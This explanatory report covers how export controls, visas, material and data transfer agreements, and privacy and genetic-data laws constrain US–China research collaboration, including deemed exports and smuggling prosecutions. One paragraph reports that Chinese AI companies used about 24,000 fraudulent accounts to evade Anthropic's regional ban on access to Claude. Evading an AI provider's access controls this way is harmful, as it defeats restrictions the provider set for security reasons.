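# Export controls, visa restrictions and restrictive agreements as barriers to international research

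## What can stop a research project at a border?

Laboratories in different countries exchange samples, data and equipment, share computing time and unpublished know-how, and hire each other's graduates. Governments and private owners can limit all of these exchanges. An export control is a law that requires a government licence before listed goods, software or technical knowledge go to a foreign place, organisation or person. Visa restrictions limit which foreigners may enter a country to study or work. Restrictive agreements are private contracts in which the owner of a material or dataset limits what the recipient may do with it. Disputes over these limits are most intense between the United States and China.

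A single project can run into most of these barriers. Suppose a cancer laboratory at a US university wants to know why certain tumours stop responding to a drug. In the coming year, its head plans to hire a postdoctoral researcher from China who simulates tumour cells on computers, get a line of drug-resistant cells from a hospital in Heidelberg, let a partner group in Shanghai run simulations on the laboratory's computing cluster, and present the results at a conference in Lyon.

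### Four plans and what can stop them

A foreign postdoc needs a visa, which is permission to travel to a country's border and request entry. Foreign postdocs in the United States mostly use the J-1, a visa for exchange visitors. *美国政府对博士后签证的调查令科学家担忧* (文, 2026) reports US National Science Foundation figures showing that 58% of the nearly 70,000 postdocs employed by American universities in science, engineering and health in 2024 held temporary visas. A consular officer can refuse a visa application or hold it for weeks or months of extra security review, known as administrative processing. *Trade wars and other geopolitical tensions strain US–China scientific collaborations* (Physics Today, 2019) describes a Chinese physicist who waited months for a visa to return to the United States, even after working there for many years.

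Export controls can still apply after a researcher gets a visa. US law treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's country (a "deemed export"). Boston College's *Key Definitions* includes demonstrations and oral briefings among its examples of a release. A laboratory might hire a foreign postdoc and still need a licence before explaining how a particular instrument works.

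The first barrier for the cells from Heidelberg is a private contract. The hospital owns the cells and will want a material transfer agreement, which sets the terms on which one institution gives another a research material. Much of what goes into such contracts is harmless. Problems arise, according to COGR's *Materials Transfer in Academia* (2021), a guide from an association of almost 200 US research institutions, when a provider wants the right to approve publications or ownership of whatever the recipient makes with the material. The head of the laboratory cannot sign the agreement, because only an authorised officer can bind the university. The hospital may also have a strong bargaining position, since, as COGR points out, a researcher can usually find many sources of money but often only one source of a critical material. If the hospital sent patients' genetic data and no cells, the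 two sides would need a data use agreement, which sets who may use a dataset, for what purpose and under what safeguards. At Harvard, a different office from the one for material transfers handles data use agreements.

Customs can stop a shipment of research materials even when the contract is signed. US Customs and Border Protection counts cell lines among the biological materials that must arrive with an accurate description and the right papers, and its officers may turn back a shipment without them. The papers required depend on the cells. If they carry an infectious agent, the laboratory needs a permit from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) before importing them, according to CDC's *Import Permit Program FactSheet* (2024). If nobody suspects an infection, a certification statement is enough, according to the University of Iowa's *CDC Importer Certification Statement*.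 These rules are unrelated to rivalry between states, but they can still ruin an experiment. COGR warns that materials without proper documents may be held in quarantine and damaged in transit.

Nothing physical moves when the Shanghai group logs in to the cluster, and for years US export rules left such access largely alone. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses most exports, concluded that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside its regulations, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley describes this history in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS took a similar view of foreigners using software on an American server from abroad, so long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Under these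 interpretations, the Shanghai group may run its jobs. A shared folder of controlled source code is treated differently, because the official definition of an export in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* covers any transmission out of the United States, "in any manner".

In November 2026 BIS narrowed this freedom by requiring exporters to get a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 in total processing performance, or roughly 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. This measure multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it handles. BIS aimed the rule at big data centres in third countries, not at a cancer laboratory's own cluster in the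 United States. The identity of the partner is a more likely obstacle. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations, including universities, and exports to a listed organisation need a licence that BIS often refuses.

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, information that speakers distribute without limit at a conference open to the interested public counts as published. Export controls do not apply to it, with a few exceptions such as encryption software and files for printing firearms. The speaker may still be unable to travel. Andrea Liu, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, told Physics Today in 2019 that her Chinese postdoc had not been home for eight years and could not visit their collaborators in France, because he might not get back into the United States. "It's hurting his career," she said.

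If the laboratory had chosen a conference in China, the university might have objected as well. That same year, a physics professor in Texas received a letter from his employer about a conference he planned to co-chair in China. He had not filed the travel paperwork, the host university was on a Commerce Department list, and his co-chair belonged to a Chinese recruitment programme. He went ahead anyway, and Physics Today found that he had so far faced no consequences. If the conference were in the United States, the Shanghai partners might not get their visas in time. At least 20 Chinese scientists missed the American Physical Society's March meeting in 2019 for that reason.

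### What the limit is on, and who sets it

Things, knowledge and people cross borders differently. The cells are a thing, and an officer can open a box of them at a port. The simulation code is knowledge, which can leave in an e-mail or a conversation with no officer present, so a law on knowledge depends mostly on researchers knowing and following the rules. People carry knowledge with them and also need travel papers, so one Chinese postdoc can run into both visa law and export law.

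Limits also differ in who sets them. The hospital in Heidelberg acts as a private party, whose power comes from owning the cells and from the contract the university signs. It may well be a public hospital, but a public body that signs a material transfer agreement acts as a party to a contract and not as a government. A state can also forbid an exchange by law, without anyone's agreement. A state that pays for research can attach conditions to the money, which bind only those who take it. By 2019, for instance, the US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation had both restricted participation in foreign recruitment programmes. Grant terms can also promote sharing. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, expects the scientists it pays to share their research tools with as few restrictions as possible, and COGR notes that this is now a condition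 of funding.

| What the limit is on | Private party, by contract | State, by law | State as funder, by grant terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Things | The hospital forbids the laboratory to pass the cells on | Customs officers turn back a box without papers | The funder requires the laboratory to share its own cell lines |
| Knowledge | The hospital claims the right to approve publications | BIS requires a licence before controlled code goes to Shanghai | The funder reserves the right to review results before publication |
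| People | A second employer abroad claims whatever the researcher invents | A consular officer refuses the visa | The funder bars its grantees from a foreign recruitment programme |

Betty Tsang, a physicist at Michigan State University, received a real offer like that of the second employer in the table. It would have given her three months a year in a well-equipped Chinese laboratory, but she turned it down because the fine print gave the Chinese institution the patents and copyrights in everything she produced during the contract period.

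These categories affect one another, as the cell line example shows. US export controls exclude technology that arises from fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. Suppose the hospital's lawyer in Heidelberg, wanting only to protect patents, asks for the right to veto publications, and the university agrees in order to get the cells. The laboratory's unpublished methods may then lose that exclusion and come under the export regulations. Most of them would still need no licence, because BIS does not require one for everything its regulations cover. But if one method were on the control list, teaching it to the postdoc from China could require a licence.

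Some obstacles have no rule behind them. Written requirements for hiring Chinese nationals at Los Alamos National Laboratory did not change in 2019, yet Alan Hurd, who oversaw the lab's collaborations with universities, told Physics Today that hiring managers were "frequently avoiding Chinese candidates" after a memo from the Department of Energy. Another scientist's institution turned down his trip to a conference in China to avoid asking the department for approval. It is hard to say who set these limits, because the institutions made the decisions but the government created the worry behind them.

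Four US departments matter most for what follows:

- The Commerce Department, through BIS, runs the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses.
- The State Department issues visas at its consulates and runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export code for military items.
- The Department of Homeland Security, to which CBP belongs, inspects people and cargo at the border and oversees foreigners' immigration status once they are in the country.
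- The Treasury Department administers sanctions, which restrict or forbid dealings with particular countries, organisations or people.

Sanctions can be much broader than export controls. If the partner group were in Tehran instead of Shanghai, the laboratory could need permission to send even items that are not on any control list.

### Why the matter has sharpened since 2018

For decades American policy encouraged the kind of project described here. The United States and China signed an agreement in 1979 that enabled formal collaborations and student exchanges, and by the 2017–18 academic year more than 360,000 Chinese students were in the United States. Ithaka S+R's *Understanding the Changing Terms of US–Sino Research Collaboration* dates the change to 2018, when federal officials began to treat foreign influence on research as a security problem. In February of that year FBI director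 Christopher Wray testified that China was using university staff to collect information and that universities were naive about it. The Justice Department later started the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions. The president also issued a memorandum on research security, the rules and checks meant to stop foreign governments from improperly obtaining research or influencing researchers. In October 2022 the government imposed controls on advanced chips.

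Some people question whether the danger justified the response. Physics Today found nobody who doubted that some researchers had stolen ideas or secretly drawn two salaries. But David Gross, a Nobel laureate and then president of the American Physical Society, said that the scale was unknown, and that a few bad cases among hundreds or thousands of scientists would not justify frightening the rest away. Prosecutors also made mistakes. In 2015 they charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sending restricted technology to China, then dropped the charges four months later after it emerged that they had misread their evidence. By 2019 his research group had shrunk from 15 people to 3.

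Denis Simon, then executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University near Shanghai, said that cooperation between the United States and China went smoothly while China was the weaker partner and gained more from it. He said it became suspect when China caught up, which was also when the United States had more to gain.

The pace has picked up again in 2026. In July the Trump administration announced tighter limits on how long foreign students and exchange visitors may stay, ending a policy that dated from 1978, according to China Daily's *White House tightens rules for visa holders* (2026). In October federal investigators were looking into nine universities' use of J-1 visas. Vice President Vance complained about fraud and low wages and did not mention spies in the remarks that 文 quoted, so it would be a mistake to attribute every new barrier to security.

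### When one path closes

A refusal at one step need not end the project. Researchers may be able to route around the limit, which means reaching the same research goal another way, by bargaining, substituting something else, moving the work or breaking the rule.

To get the cells, the university can negotiate the publication clause. It can also look for a similar line in a public repository such as the American Type Culture Collection, or buy one from a company licensed to sell it, if a suitable line is available there. If the postdoc cannot get a visa, the work might move to Europe, where Haiyan Gao, a physicist at Duke University, saw Chinese colleagues putting more of their effort as early as 2019. Conferences can move too. In Undark's *The Uncertain Future of International Scientific Collaboration*, Peter Hall, a computer scientist in New York, recalls many calls to move Crypto, a cryptography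 meeting held in Santa Barbara for more than four decades, to a country with easier visas. The Shanghai group may not need the American cluster, since Liu described a former postdoc in China whose computing resources "far exceed what we have here".

These workarounds all have drawbacks. A substitute cell line may lack the mutation that made the Heidelberg line interesting, and a postdoc in Europe cannot do bench work in an American lab.

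Regulators sometimes also close a workaround after people start using it. After the United States restricted the sale of advanced chips to China, Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres elsewhere. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) named Megaspeed International, a Singapore company suspected of selling such access. BIS (2026) said its November rule was meant to keep companies from getting around the existing restrictions in this way. The hospital in Heidelberg, by contrast, cannot rewrite a repository's terms if the laboratory finds a similar line there.

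## What must be signed and stamped before a sample or dataset can travel?

Data, like the cells from Heidelberg, can need both a contract and a government's permission to cross a border. Suppose the hospital also offers the genome sequences and treatment records of 600 cancer patients, so the American laboratory can check whether what it sees in the cells also happens in people.

### What the hospital and the university agree

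A material transfer agreement usually begins by stating how the material may be used. The hospital allows research on a named project, but forbids commercial work and putting the cells into a patient. To use the cells in a second project, the laboratory has to ask again. A clause on onward transfer restricts the cells to the requesting scientist's group, so the partners in Shanghai have to apply to Heidelberg for a vial even if the American laboratory has plenty.

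Lawyers argue most about rights over results. Nobody disputes that the hospital still owns the cells and their descendants, but if the laboratory uses them to discover a drug, the hospital may want a share of it. A "reach-through" clause gives the supplier ownership of whatever the recipient invents with the material, a licence to it, or royalties. Universities have good reason to resist these clauses, because one project may use materials from five suppliers and the university cannot promise the same invention to all of them.

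The hospital may also ask to see manuscripts before the laboratory submits them, often 30 to 60 days ahead, so that it can file a patent or remove confidential details. An academic laboratory can tolerate a short delay, but a veto is much worse and can also cause the laboratory to lose its exemption from export controls.

A data use agreement covers the same matters for different reasons. Permitted use depends on what the patients consented to, which neither institution can widen by itself. The agreement names the people who may open the files, sets out how they must store them, forbids them to work out who the patients are, and requires them to delete or return everything at the end. Limits on onward transfer are usually stricter than for cells, because files are easy to copy and the hospital cannot get the copies back. When the hospital reviews a manuscript, it may be checking for tables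 detailed enough for a reader to recognise a patient. Sometimes the law requires the agreement, as US health privacy rules do before a hospital shares research records from which it has removed the names but not the dates or postcodes.

### How often researchers get what they ask for

Walsh, Cho and Cohen (2007), in *Where Excludability Matters*, measured how much trouble such terms cause. They wanted to know whether patents were impeding academic biology. In autumn 2004 they mailed a questionnaire to 1,125 researchers at American universities, hospitals, government laboratories and non-profit institutes. They received 414 replies, from 40% of the eligible people the questionnaire reached. They added 93 academics working on three heavily patented proteins of great interest to drug companies, where trouble seemed most likely.

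Patents mattered very little. Of 381 researchers, 32 believed they had used patented knowledge in the previous two years. Four of them had changed their approach because of it, five had lost more than a month, and nobody had given up a line of research. The reason is that only 5% of researchers regularly checked for patents, so most had no idea whether they were infringing one.

Getting hold of materials was harder. About three quarters of the researchers had requested a material in those two years. Other academics failed to supply 18% of what they asked for, and companies failed to supply 33%, though academics said they had turned down only 6% of requests from colleagues. For every ten researchers, slightly more than one project a year was abandoned because another academic had not sent something. In the three protein fields, 30% of researchers had not received the last material they asked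 for, while only 3% had stopped a project because of a patent.

Cohen and Walsh, in *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, concluded that academics exclude one another mainly through secrecy and by withholding materials. A patent owner has the right to sue, but that is not much use against a scientist whose experiments the owner never hears about. The owner of a cell line can prevent others from using it by refusing to share it.

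Material transfer agreements caused fewer problems than their reputation suggests. Only 42% of requests led the supplier to ask for one, and 11% led to a negotiation of more than a month. In 8% of cases, the researcher had to stop work for over a month during negotiations. A request for an agreement was even a slightly good sign, because it meant the supplier was willing to deal. Refusals had more to do with competition and the effort of filling requests. Each additional laboratory competing with the supplier was associated with about 8% more refusals, and each additional request per $100,000 of the supplier's budget with about 4% more. The odds of getting a drug were roughly a tenth of the odds for other materials.

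Companies drove much harder bargains than universities did. Walsh and colleagues found these rates:

| | Academic supplier | Company supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Did not supply the material | 18% | 33% |
| Asked for a material transfer agreement | 35% | 70% |
| Agreement asked for reach-through rights | 29% | 63% |
| Agreement asked for royalties | 12% | 32% |
| Agreement restricted publication | 18% | 58% |
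| Negotiation stopped the research for over a month | 6% | 16% |

The difference in the last row could be chance, since few requests went to companies. Suppliers asked for reach-through rights in 38% of agreements, and bargaining reduced the share to 29% in the final versions.

The survey is more than twenty years old, and refusals were already becoming more common when it was done. Campbell and colleagues had found that genomics researchers were refused about 10% of what they requested in 1997–99, and the comparable figure for 2003–04 was 18%. The respondents also all worked in the United States, and the rates distinguish academics from companies but not American suppliers from foreign ones. Involving a second country's lawyers is unlikely to speed up a transfer, but these figures don't show how much difficulty a border adds.

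### What happened when DuPont relaxed its terms

Surveys of this kind miss research that nobody started. Researchers with a half-formed idea may look at the terms and work on something else instead. *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found a way to look for this missing research.

In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of engineered mouse. Oncomice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer. Cre-lox mice let scientists switch off a chosen gene in a chosen tissue. DuPont demanded costly licences, annual reports on the research and reach-through rights over later discoveries. Under pressure from scientists, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated new terms for Cre-lox mice in 1998 and for oncomice in 1999. Academics could then get a mouse by filling in a one-page form and paying a small fee, according to the American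 Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). DuPont gave up royalties and reach-through claims on academic work. The Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit mouse repository in Maine, would breed and distribute the mice.

Nothing changed for "knock-out" mice, in which scientists have disabled a gene throughout the body. The University of Utah held a patent on that technique but had never enforced it. These mice could therefore serve as a comparison to estimate what would have happened to DuPont's mice without the agreements.

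In a working draft of the paper, Murray and colleagues (2008) used citations as a rough count of how much each mouse strain was used, since scientists who use a strain normally cite the article that describes it. Of the 2,171 such articles they collected, 28 described Cre-lox mice, 102 described oncomice, and the other 2,041 described knock-out mice or mice with natural mutations. They compared the change in yearly citations to the DuPont mice with the change over the same years for the rest. Their model gave every article its own baseline and allowed for its age and the calendar year, so a famous mouse or a busy year for mouse genetics could not by itself produce an effect.

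Citations to DuPont's mice rose by about 30% relative to the others. The rise was 22% in the first three years after a short lag for publication, and 43% after that. Newcomers accounted for most of it. Citations from senior scientists who had never used a given mouse rose by 38%, while those from previous users rose by 13%, which was not statistically different from zero. The subject matter also broadened. The number of keywords new to a given mouse rose by 26%, while the number of familiar ones did not rise.

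Cre-lox mice had been hard to get on any terms before the agreement. Afterwards, basic research with them more than doubled, while applied research did not change. Researchers could already get oncomice from the Jackson Laboratory, so the main change was that DuPont dropped its reach-through claims on later inventions. Applied research with oncomice then rose by 57%, but basic research did not rise significantly. Lack of access seems to have held back exploratory work, and reach-through claims seem to have held back work close to a product, though the Cre-lox evidence is limited to 28 articles.

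Murray and colleagues found no fall in the creation of new engineered mice after the agreements, at least among academics, which weakens the usual defence that inventors need strict terms. A better objection is that NIH chose these mice because they were in high demand, so their use might have been about to rise anyway. In their draft, Murray and colleagues report no significant upward trend before the agreements, but they acknowledge that their year-by-year estimates are imprecise. The direction of the effect seems fairly certain, but its exact size is much less so.

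This is compatible with the finding that patents hardly matter. Researchers noticed DuPont's patents, which might otherwise have gone unread, because the company also controlled who could obtain the mice.

### Lawful ways past a contract

Few laboratories have NIH to negotiate for them, so the simplest alternative is a standard contract that both sides have already accepted. NIH published the Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement (UBMTA) in 1995 for transfers between non-profit institutions. A university signs the master agreement once, and each transfer after that needs only a short letter. The supplier keeps ownership of the material and its descendants. The recipient owns the new things it makes, provided they do not contain the original material, and the agreement expressly states that it may not be used to delay publication. Most signatories are American, but an institution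 that never signed, such as a German hospital, can still adopt the text for a single transfer if its lawyers are willing.

The UBMTA does not let the recipient pass the original material on to others. The OpenMTA, which the BioBricks Foundation and the British research centre OpenPlant launched in 2018, allows both redistribution and commercial use. It suits materials that nobody expects to sell, and a hospital that hopes to license its cells will probably refuse to use it.

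Repositories spare scientists much of the effort of sharing materials, which was a reason for many of the refusals in the survey. Addgene, a non-profit organisation near Boston, stores plasmids, small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. A scientist deposits a plasmid once, and Addgene then handles the copying, the shipping and the agreement for everyone who asks. This also makes it harder for the depositor to turn away a rival.

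Remaking the material is usually legal too. Walsh and colleagues asked researchers to rate, from 1 to 5, their reasons for not making it themselves. Time and cost scored 4.3, lack of skill or equipment 3.1, and patents only 1.6, although patents scored 3.2 when the material was a drug. How practical remaking is depends on the material. A laboratory can order a plasmid from a DNA synthesis company if the sequence is public, but it cannot remake a tumour that grew in one patient in Heidelberg, so it has to look for another supplier with a similar line.

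Contracts also limit access to AI models, which researchers now use to write code and analyse data. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies anywhere in the world that are more than half owned by firms from unsupported regions. In February 2026 it reported that three Chinese AI companies had nonetheless used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A research group in Shanghai can comply by using a model that its developer has released for download or one sold in China.

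### What governments require for the cells

Once the contract is signed, the American laboratory has to show that the shipment is safe. Besides following the CDC's rules on infectious agents, it may have to satisfy the Department of Agriculture, which deals with threats to farms. The department requires permits for plant diseases and for much material that comes from livestock. This can include the calf serum in which laboratories grow human cells, so even for a human sample, a scientist may have to find out where the calves lived.

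Human cells fall outside two treaties that cover many other samples. The first is CITES, the 1973 convention on trade in endangered species, which covers roughly 40,000 species of animals and plants. It applies to blood, tissue and DNA as well as whole animals. For the most threatened species, the sender needs an export permit and the recipient needs an import permit. For most of the others, an export permit is enough. Registered scientific institutions can lend or give one another preserved museum specimens under a simple label, but this exception does not cover every fresh blood sample. CITES has no general exemption for small quantities, so a few drops of blood from a wild ape can require the same two permits as the whole animal.

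The Nagoya Protocol, in force since 2014, is about fairness rather than conservation. It is based on the idea that a country has rights over the genetic material of its wild plants, animals and microbes, and should share in what others earn from it. A scientist who wants to study a soil bacterium from Kenya needs the government's prior consent and a contract on how to share the benefits, which might be money, training or joint authorship. The United States has not joined the protocol, but an American who collects in a country that has must still follow that country's rules. European Union law also requires researchers in Europe to keep evidence that they obtained such material lawfully, so a laboratory in Heidelberg might turn down a sample from an American colleague who has lost the paperwork.

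### What governments require for the data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation applies when the 600 patients' records leave Heidelberg, even though no officer inspects them. It treats genetic and health data as especially sensitive, and it still covers the records if the hospital replaces names with codes but keeps the key. The hospital needs a legal ground to send the records to an American university, usually a set of standard contract clauses that the European Commission issued in 2021. Both sides sign the clauses and may not change the protections. Some American public institutions find them hard to sign because the clauses put the recipient under European courts and regulators.

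China also controls this kind of data, but pays more attention to who benefits. Under regulations of 2019 and detailed rules of 2023, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese human genetic material in China, or send it abroad themselves. They must work with a Chinese institution, and most joint projects need government approval. Exporting physical samples requires a separate approval. Before the Shanghai group shares genetic data with the American laboratory, it must notify the authorities and give them a copy. Genome sequences from more than 500 people require a security review, so a Chinese dataset as large as Heidelberg's would need one. The Chinese partner must take a real part in the research, and the two sides must share any patents.

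China has enforced these rules against its own institutions. In 2018 the science ministry made public a penalty against the genomics company BGI and Huashan Hospital in Shanghai. The two had worked without permission with the University of Oxford on a study of depression, and some of the genetic data had gone abroad over the internet.

The United States had no comparable barrier until April 2025, when a Justice Department rule on bulk sensitive data took effect. It applies to six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. Americans may not sell or license large sets of genetic data to those countries, or to organisations and people closely tied to them. A set counts as large if it holds genome sequences from more than 100 Americans or ordinary health records from more than 10,000. For health records, the rule permits some dealings, such as hiring a supplier, under security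 conditions. The rule still applies if names are removed, and it also covers blood or tissue from which someone could read the same genetic data.

The rule affects less academic research than its thresholds suggest. It targets commercial dealings, so it generally doesn't apply to a collaboration in which nobody pays or gives anything in return for the data. It also exempts federally funded work. But these exemptions may not help a laboratory that relies on NIH's own collections, because in the same month NIH closed its controlled-access databases to institutions in the same six countries.

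The rule also applies when Americans sell or license bulk data to buyers outside the six countries of concern, which include China. They must make the buyer promise not to pass the data on to any of the six. An ordinary commercial contract with a German company could therefore include an American security restriction.

### Frog embryos, a fungus and some worms

In February 2025 customs officers in Boston stopped Kseniia Petrova, a Russian scientist at Harvard Medical School, who had undeclared frog embryos in her suitcase. Meduza's *US court drops criminal case against Russian scientist Kseniia Petrova* (2026) reports that she was carrying them from France at her adviser's request. An officer cancelled her visa, and she spent almost four months in detention. WBUR's *Harvard researcher accused of smuggling frog embryos faces additional charges* (2025) reports that a grand jury indicted her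 in June for smuggling, concealing a material fact and making a false statement.

In April 2026 Judge Christina Reiss ruled in Petrova's visa case that customs officers have no power to cancel a visa because they suspect someone of smuggling biological samples. The Department of Homeland Security replied that officers had detained her lawfully after she lied to them (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026). Another ruling allowed Petrova to obtain evidence for her claim that the administration had singled her out. Prosecutors dropped the smuggling charges in November 2026, calling that claim "meritless" and saying that continuing would take attention away from more important matters, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Will Drop Smuggling Charges Against Russian-Born Harvard Medical School Scientist* (2026).

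In 2024, officers at Detroit's airport caught a Chinese scientist, Zunyong Liu, with small samples of the fungus *Fusarium graminearum*. In June 2025 the FBI arrested his girlfriend, Yunqing Jian, a researcher at the University of Michigan, and accused her of conspiring with him to study the fungus there. It attacks wheat, barley, maize and rice, and costs farmers billions of dollars a year, according to CBS News' *Chinese national who smuggled pathogens into Michigan has been deported, FBI says*. But it already causes this damage throughout the United States, according to Food Manufacturing's *What Is Fusarium Graminearum*. Roger Innes, an Indiana University expert who reviewed the evidence for Jian's lawyers, saw no risk to anyone in the country.

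Innes was working for the defence, and permits exist partly because a foreign strain of a familiar disease can behave differently from the local one. Still, Jian's sentence was lighter than courts give to people who threaten the food supply. She pleaded guilty in November 2025 to smuggling and lying to the FBI. The judge called the case "very strange" and added no time to the five months she had already spent in custody (Michigan Public, 2025). The government then deported her. Liu had already returned to China.

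A second Michigan case involved mostly tiny transparent worms, which laboratories use to study traits such as light sensitivity. Chengxuan Han had posted them from China to colleagues before arriving for a temporary stay at the university. In September 2025 she pleaded no contest to smuggling and making false statements, and the government deported her after three months in jail. Prosecutors also charged three Chinese colleagues, two with conspiring to help her and one with making false statements. All three spent more than three months in jail before a judge dismissed their cases in February 2026 at the Justice Department's request. Defence lawyers told Michigan Public that the Chinese consulate in Chicago had intervened, and prosecutors would not comment (*3 UM scientists were charged in worm smuggling scheme*, 2026).

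The government had some reason to object to the mislabelled worms, because an inspector who opens such a packet cannot quickly tell a harmless worm from something more dangerous. Ray Cassar, a lawyer for one of the three, said that Han had probably not labelled the packages properly because she did not want inspectors to hold them up. But Attorney General Pam Bondi had spoken of foreigners who "advance a malicious agenda", and the outcomes do not support that description. Of the six researchers whom the United States jailed in the three affairs, two were convicted, and neither was sentenced to more than the time already served.

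## When does explaining something to a colleague count as an export?

Customs officers found the frog embryos and the worms by opening luggage and parcels. No officer sits in on a laboratory meeting, so American law relies on researchers and their universities to notice when a conversation is an export. To apply the deemed export rule, a university has to answer five questions:

1. Is the technology on a control list?
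2. Is the recipient a foreign person?
3. Which country counts as the recipient's own?
4. Does an exclusion apply?
5. Would sending the same technology to that country require a licence?

It often makes sense to start with the exclusion, because if one applies, nobody has to answer the rest.

### What counts, and who counts

"Technology" in the EAR means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. BIS lists the kinds it controls in the Commerce Control List, and much ordinary laboratory talk falls outside it. For most entries, information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of operating, installing, maintaining, repairing, overhauling and refurbishing the item. Showing a visitor how to operate a controlled instrument is therefore usually fine, but handing over the drawings needed to build one may not be.

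With software, the rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the compiled form that a computer runs. So a foreign student may be allowed to run a program but not to see its source code. Letting her use a controlled machine isn't a deemed export either, unless she learns controlled technology from it.

BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* counts students, tourists, sailors and diplomats as foreign persons, but not American citizens, holders of a green card (permanent residence), refugees or people with asylum. A Chinese citizen with a green card can therefore learn controlled technology in an American laboratory without a licence, while a Chinese citizen on a student visa may need one. Immigration status is easy to check, but it is only a rough guide to who might pass the technology on.

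For people with ties to several countries, BIS generally goes by their most recent citizenship or permanent residence. It treats an engineer who was born in Iran and later became Canadian as Canadian. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports*. ITAR, the military code, is stricter and counts every country where the person holds or has ever held citizenship, as Boston College explains, so it treats the same engineer as both Canadian and Iranian.

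A licence is necessary only if sending the technology to the recipient's country would require one, so a German student can often learn without a licence what a Chinese student cannot. The application is intrusive. BIS's *Activities That Are Not Deemed Reexports* includes guidelines that call for the person's degrees, jobs and military service, and an explanation of any gaps. Describing the person's planned work as "for research purposes" is too vague. The employer also has to put a dollar value on the knowledge, usually one dollar per person.

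BIS's stated policy is to approve an application if BIS would license the technology's export to the person's home country, it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion, and the employer agrees to its conditions. Under the standard conditions, the licence lasts two years, and the foreign colleague certifies in writing that he or she will get any authorisation BIS requires before passing the technology on.

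Some employers have to consider deemed exports before the person arrives, because Form I-129, the petition for certain work visas, includes a certification about them, as New Mexico Consortium's *Deemed Export* describes. Universities don't file that form for students or for postdocs on J-1 visas, so the visa paperwork doesn't require them to consider the question.

### What openness protects

Most American academics never apply for a deemed export licence, because of the fundamental research exclusion. BIS's *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* covers work whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the research community", as long as the researchers have accepted no proprietary or security restrictions. If they intend to publish their results, they may discuss them with anyone in the laboratory before the paper appears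 and, according to BIS, even if a journal rejects it.

Separate exclusions cover information that is already public and the teaching of ordinary university courses. The research exclusion therefore matters most in the months or years between a discovery and its publication. A postdoc who has spent two years learning why a process fails knows a good deal that will never be in a paper. The research exclusion covers this know-how less clearly, because BIS's text includes only what researchers intend to publish.

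The exclusion covers only what the research produces. The University of Hawaii tells its researchers that "output data" may be open to foreign colleagues while a sponsor's "input data" remains restricted. Controlled equipment is also outside the exclusion, so a laboratory may need a licence to lend a controlled infrared camera to a partner in Shanghai, even if the two groups will publish every image.

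Universities also warn against relying on the exclusion abroad. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says it does not cover research outside the United States or collaborations with prohibited parties. BIS's text has no such geographical limit, but the ITAR version covers only accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States. A university unsure which regulations apply has good reason to follow the narrower ITAR version.

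A single clause in a contract can remove the exclusion. The Heidelberg hospital's veto over publications was one example, and restrictions on who may work on the project can have the same effect. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that the exclusion applies only if they have accepted no citizenship limits on who may join the team. A laboratory can therefore lose the exclusion by accepting a "US citizens only" clause, even if the sponsor asked for it out of caution.

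BIS allows some kinds of review before publication. A sponsor may read a manuscript solely to check that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets, and a short delay to protect a patent is acceptable. A grant may also include a general reminder that export laws exist. Results that stopped qualifying because of restrictions on publishing them qualify again once those restrictions expire or the parties remove them.

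Researchers can easily accept a restriction by accident. BIS's definition depends on what "the researchers" have accepted, so a professor who promises a sponsor by e-mail to hold back a result may have accepted one, even if the university's contracts office has signed nothing.

### The same student on two projects

Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at an American university is working on a way to train neural networks with less electricity. For export control purposes, she is a foreign person and her country is China. But her supervisor can explain the method, show her the unfinished code and argue with her about it without a licence, because the group intends to publish the research and release its code, and nobody has accepted any restrictions. She can also run her experiments on the university's advanced chips, because using a chip doesn't give her the technology for making it.

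For a while, an AI project could also produce something on the control list. In January 2025 BIS listed the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain very powerful models. BIS announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and in November 2026 it removed the entry, according to Morrison Foerster. A university project would rarely have been large enough to qualify.

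Now suppose a chip company funds a second project, in which the student would adapt her method to an unreleased AI chip. The company gives the laboratory the design files under a non-disclosure agreement. BIS's guidelines contain a very similar example, in which a company's proprietary information may need a licence before a foreign national sees it. The exclusion doesn't cover the files, because they are an input to the research. It can still cover the student's results, as long as the company reviews her paper only to protect its own information.

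The United States requires a licence to send design technology for the most powerful AI chips to China. But eCFR's *Regional stability* shows that the rules in force in June 2026 exempted deemed exports from that requirement. If no other control covers the files, her supervisor may go through them with her in the laboratory without a licence. If she e-mails them to Shanghai or takes them home to China on a laptop, that is an ordinary export and needs a licence. BIS may have made the exemption because American chip companies employ many foreign engineers, but it seems inconsistent with the idea that telling a person is the same as telling their country.

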